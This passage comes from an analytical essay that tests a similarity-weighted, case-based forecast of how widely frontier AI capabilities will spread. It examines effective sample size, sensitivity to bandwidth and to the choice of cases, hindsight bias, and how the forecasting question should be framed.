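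Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) ask where the similarity function should come from. With plenty of data, a statistician can hide some cases, predict them from the others, and keep the width that predicts best. Each attribute can have its own width, and Shalizi notes that an irrelevant attribute tends to get a very large one, which removes its influence. Five cases are far too few for this method to be reliable, so the forecaster has to rely mostly on judgement.

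The method also doesn't account for trends. Gilboa and colleagues warn that it may predict poorly when the data follow patterns over time. The cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls every year, and an average of past outcomes doesn't reflect that decline unless the forecaster changes AI's scores.

### Copying cost moves the result more

A fourth combination, with a low entry cost and a high copying cost, makes it possible to change one score at a time:

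| | Copying cost 0.8 | Copying cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Entry cost 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Cutting the copying cost raises the forecast by 0.66 or 0.69, while cutting the entry cost raises it by only 0.17 or 0.20. A forecaster who scored only entry cost would give new AI with free copies a 0.27 chance of spreading, while one who scored only copying cost would give it a 0.88 chance.

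Of the five cases, the three that stayed in few hands all score at least 0.8 on copying cost, and the two that spread score 0.2 or less. Entry cost separates the two groups less clearly, because the first human genome was also expensive.

But genome sequencing is the only one of the five cases with a high score on one cost and a low score on the other. Without it, every case is either expensive on both or cheap on both, so we can't tell which cost made the difference. New AI with free copies would then be exactly as far from the atomic bomb as from ordinary software. The finding that copying cost matters more is plausible, since free copies make it easy for new actors to join, but it depends on a single case.

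### How many cases does a forecast rest on?

The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, it is:

*effective sample size = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)*

Shalizi's algebra shows that random variation in the outcomes gives a weighted average a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome. For *n* equally weighted cases, that variance is σ²/*n*, so one over the sum of the squared weights is the effective number of cases.

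For new AI with free copies, genome sequencing has 69 per cent of the weight, the atomic bomb and software 11 per cent each, chips 6 per cent and the Moon landing 3 per cent. The effective sample size is:

*1 ÷ (0.69² + 0.11² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.03²) ≈ 2.0*

It is 3.6 for AI for millions of users and only 1.7 for year-old AI, where ordinary software has 74 per cent of the weight. The 0.96 forecast has the least support of the three, although it looks the most confident.

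*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. A yes-or-no outcome with a true chance of 0.79 has a standard deviation of 0.41, so an effective sample size of 2 gives a standard error of 0.29. One standard error below 0.79 is 0.50.

Even that is probably optimistic. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) studies the formula as a check on computer simulations that draw weighted random samples. It shows that the formula never gives a value below 1, however bad the estimate, and leaves out bias, which can be large when the sample is small. The formula also depends only on the weights, so five copies of the same case would count as five cases. The 3.6 for AI for millions of users has a milder form of this problem, because the atomic bomb and the Moon landing were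 both American government projects within thirty years of each other and may not be independent evidence.

Arguing from nuclear history alone leaves an even smaller sample. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about this "n=1 problem". With a single case, the weight cancels out of the average, so the bomb alone gives a forecast of 0 for all three versions of AI, however closely each resembles a bomb.

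### Changing the width or the cases

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as before.

| Change | AI for millions | Year-old AI | New AI, free copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| *h* = 0.3 | 0.05 | Over 0.99 | 0.95 |
| *h* = 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Leave out genome sequencing | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Add a costly program that never leaked (0.9, 0; no) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
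| Score genome sequencing as it looked in 2001 (0.8, 0.8) | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The forecast for new AI with free copies ranges from 0.34 to 0.95. Adding one invented case, software that was very expensive to write and whose owner never released a copy, is enough to bring the forecast below 0.5. Such a case is reasonable to imagine, since some developers keep their best weights secret.

The last row corrects for hindsight. Genome sequencing has a low copying cost in the example because we now know it became cheap. A forecaster in 2001, when one more genome cost about $95 million, would have scored that cost much higher. AI's scores come from an early stage of the technology, so the fairest comparison is with how the other cases looked at the same stage. This comparison gives 0.51 instead of 0.79.

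The method also does badly on genome sequencing, the case that matters most to it. When each case is predicted from the other four, the forecast falls on the correct side of a half for all but genome sequencing, which did spread but gets only a 0.23 chance of spreading. No choice of *h* raises this above 0.25. Of the three widths in the table, 0.3 predicts the hidden cases best, but only slightly better than 0.4, and choosing a width from five cases is close to guesswork.

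Adding attributes would make things worse, because each one increases the number of cases needed. *The curse of dimensionality*, a set of lecture notes, gives a rule of thumb that ten data points along each axis requires about 10^p points for *p* attributes. By that rule, two attributes would need about a hundred cases, and the eight dimensions that *The Tragedy of Productivity* uses to compare AI with weapons would need about a hundred million.

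### Is forecasting by analogy any good?

Forecasting with structured analogies seems to beat unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts first listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new one. Their forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time. Experts who only gave an opinion were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time.

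*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that similarity-based forecasts of film revenues beat regression models. It also found, in a study of private-equity investments, that using a whole class of comparable cases worked better than using a few that the decision-maker happened to know. Films and company purchases are plentiful, but very few technologies resemble frontier AI.

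The grouping matters even when there are many cases. A project-management researcher's post, *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), describes regrouping American transit projects by features such as track length and the share of the line underground, instead of by labels such as "light rail". This changed the forecast costs and delays, and the reserve a planner would set aside. The post recommends trying several groupings and publishing how much the forecast changes between them.

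By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found models above the EU's compute threshold from about a dozen developers. Many of the compute figures are estimates from test scores, but the count is well above five, so the answer to the example's question is already known for models of roughly GPT-4's class. More than five actors had them little over two years after GPT-4's release. This outcome fits forecasts of 0.79 and 0.96 much better than 0.11, although we can't tell from one outcome which of the two higher figures is closer. It is also weak evidence about providing AI to millions of users, because a developer can train a model without owning the data centres to serve it widely.

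### State the question first, then choose the cost

Whether frontier AI appears to be spreading can depend on how "frontier" is defined. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with the number added each year rising. But if "frontier" means within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. AGI forecasts also differ in what they count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that most methods predict when a capability will be demonstrated and fewer predict when it will be widely used, which explains some of the disagreement between technical and economic forecasts.

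The example's own question has this problem, because "hold a capability" could mean training a model, having a copy of one, or running it for a large number of users. A forecaster should settle that before scoring anything, and then use the cost that an actor would actually have to pay:

| Question | Cost that bears on it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers will train the most advanced models in 2030? | Entry cost at the frontier | $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, plus research |
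| How many groups could use a known dangerous ability once the weights are public? | Copying cost, plus the chips for one copy | $110,000 to $450,000, or less if rented |
| How many companies or states could run a million agents at once? | Chips and buildings to run the copies | $7.8 billion |

None of these questions calls for spending as a share of GDP.

The way past cases are scored also has to match the forecast question. Leading-edge chips count as a "no" in the example because only three firms still make them, but they would have counted as a "yes" in 2000, when more than twenty firms did. A forecaster asking who will train the best models in 2030 needs to score each case on how many actors kept up as the technology improved. Genome sequencing might then no longer be among the closest matches, because it spread when repeating an old result became cheap.
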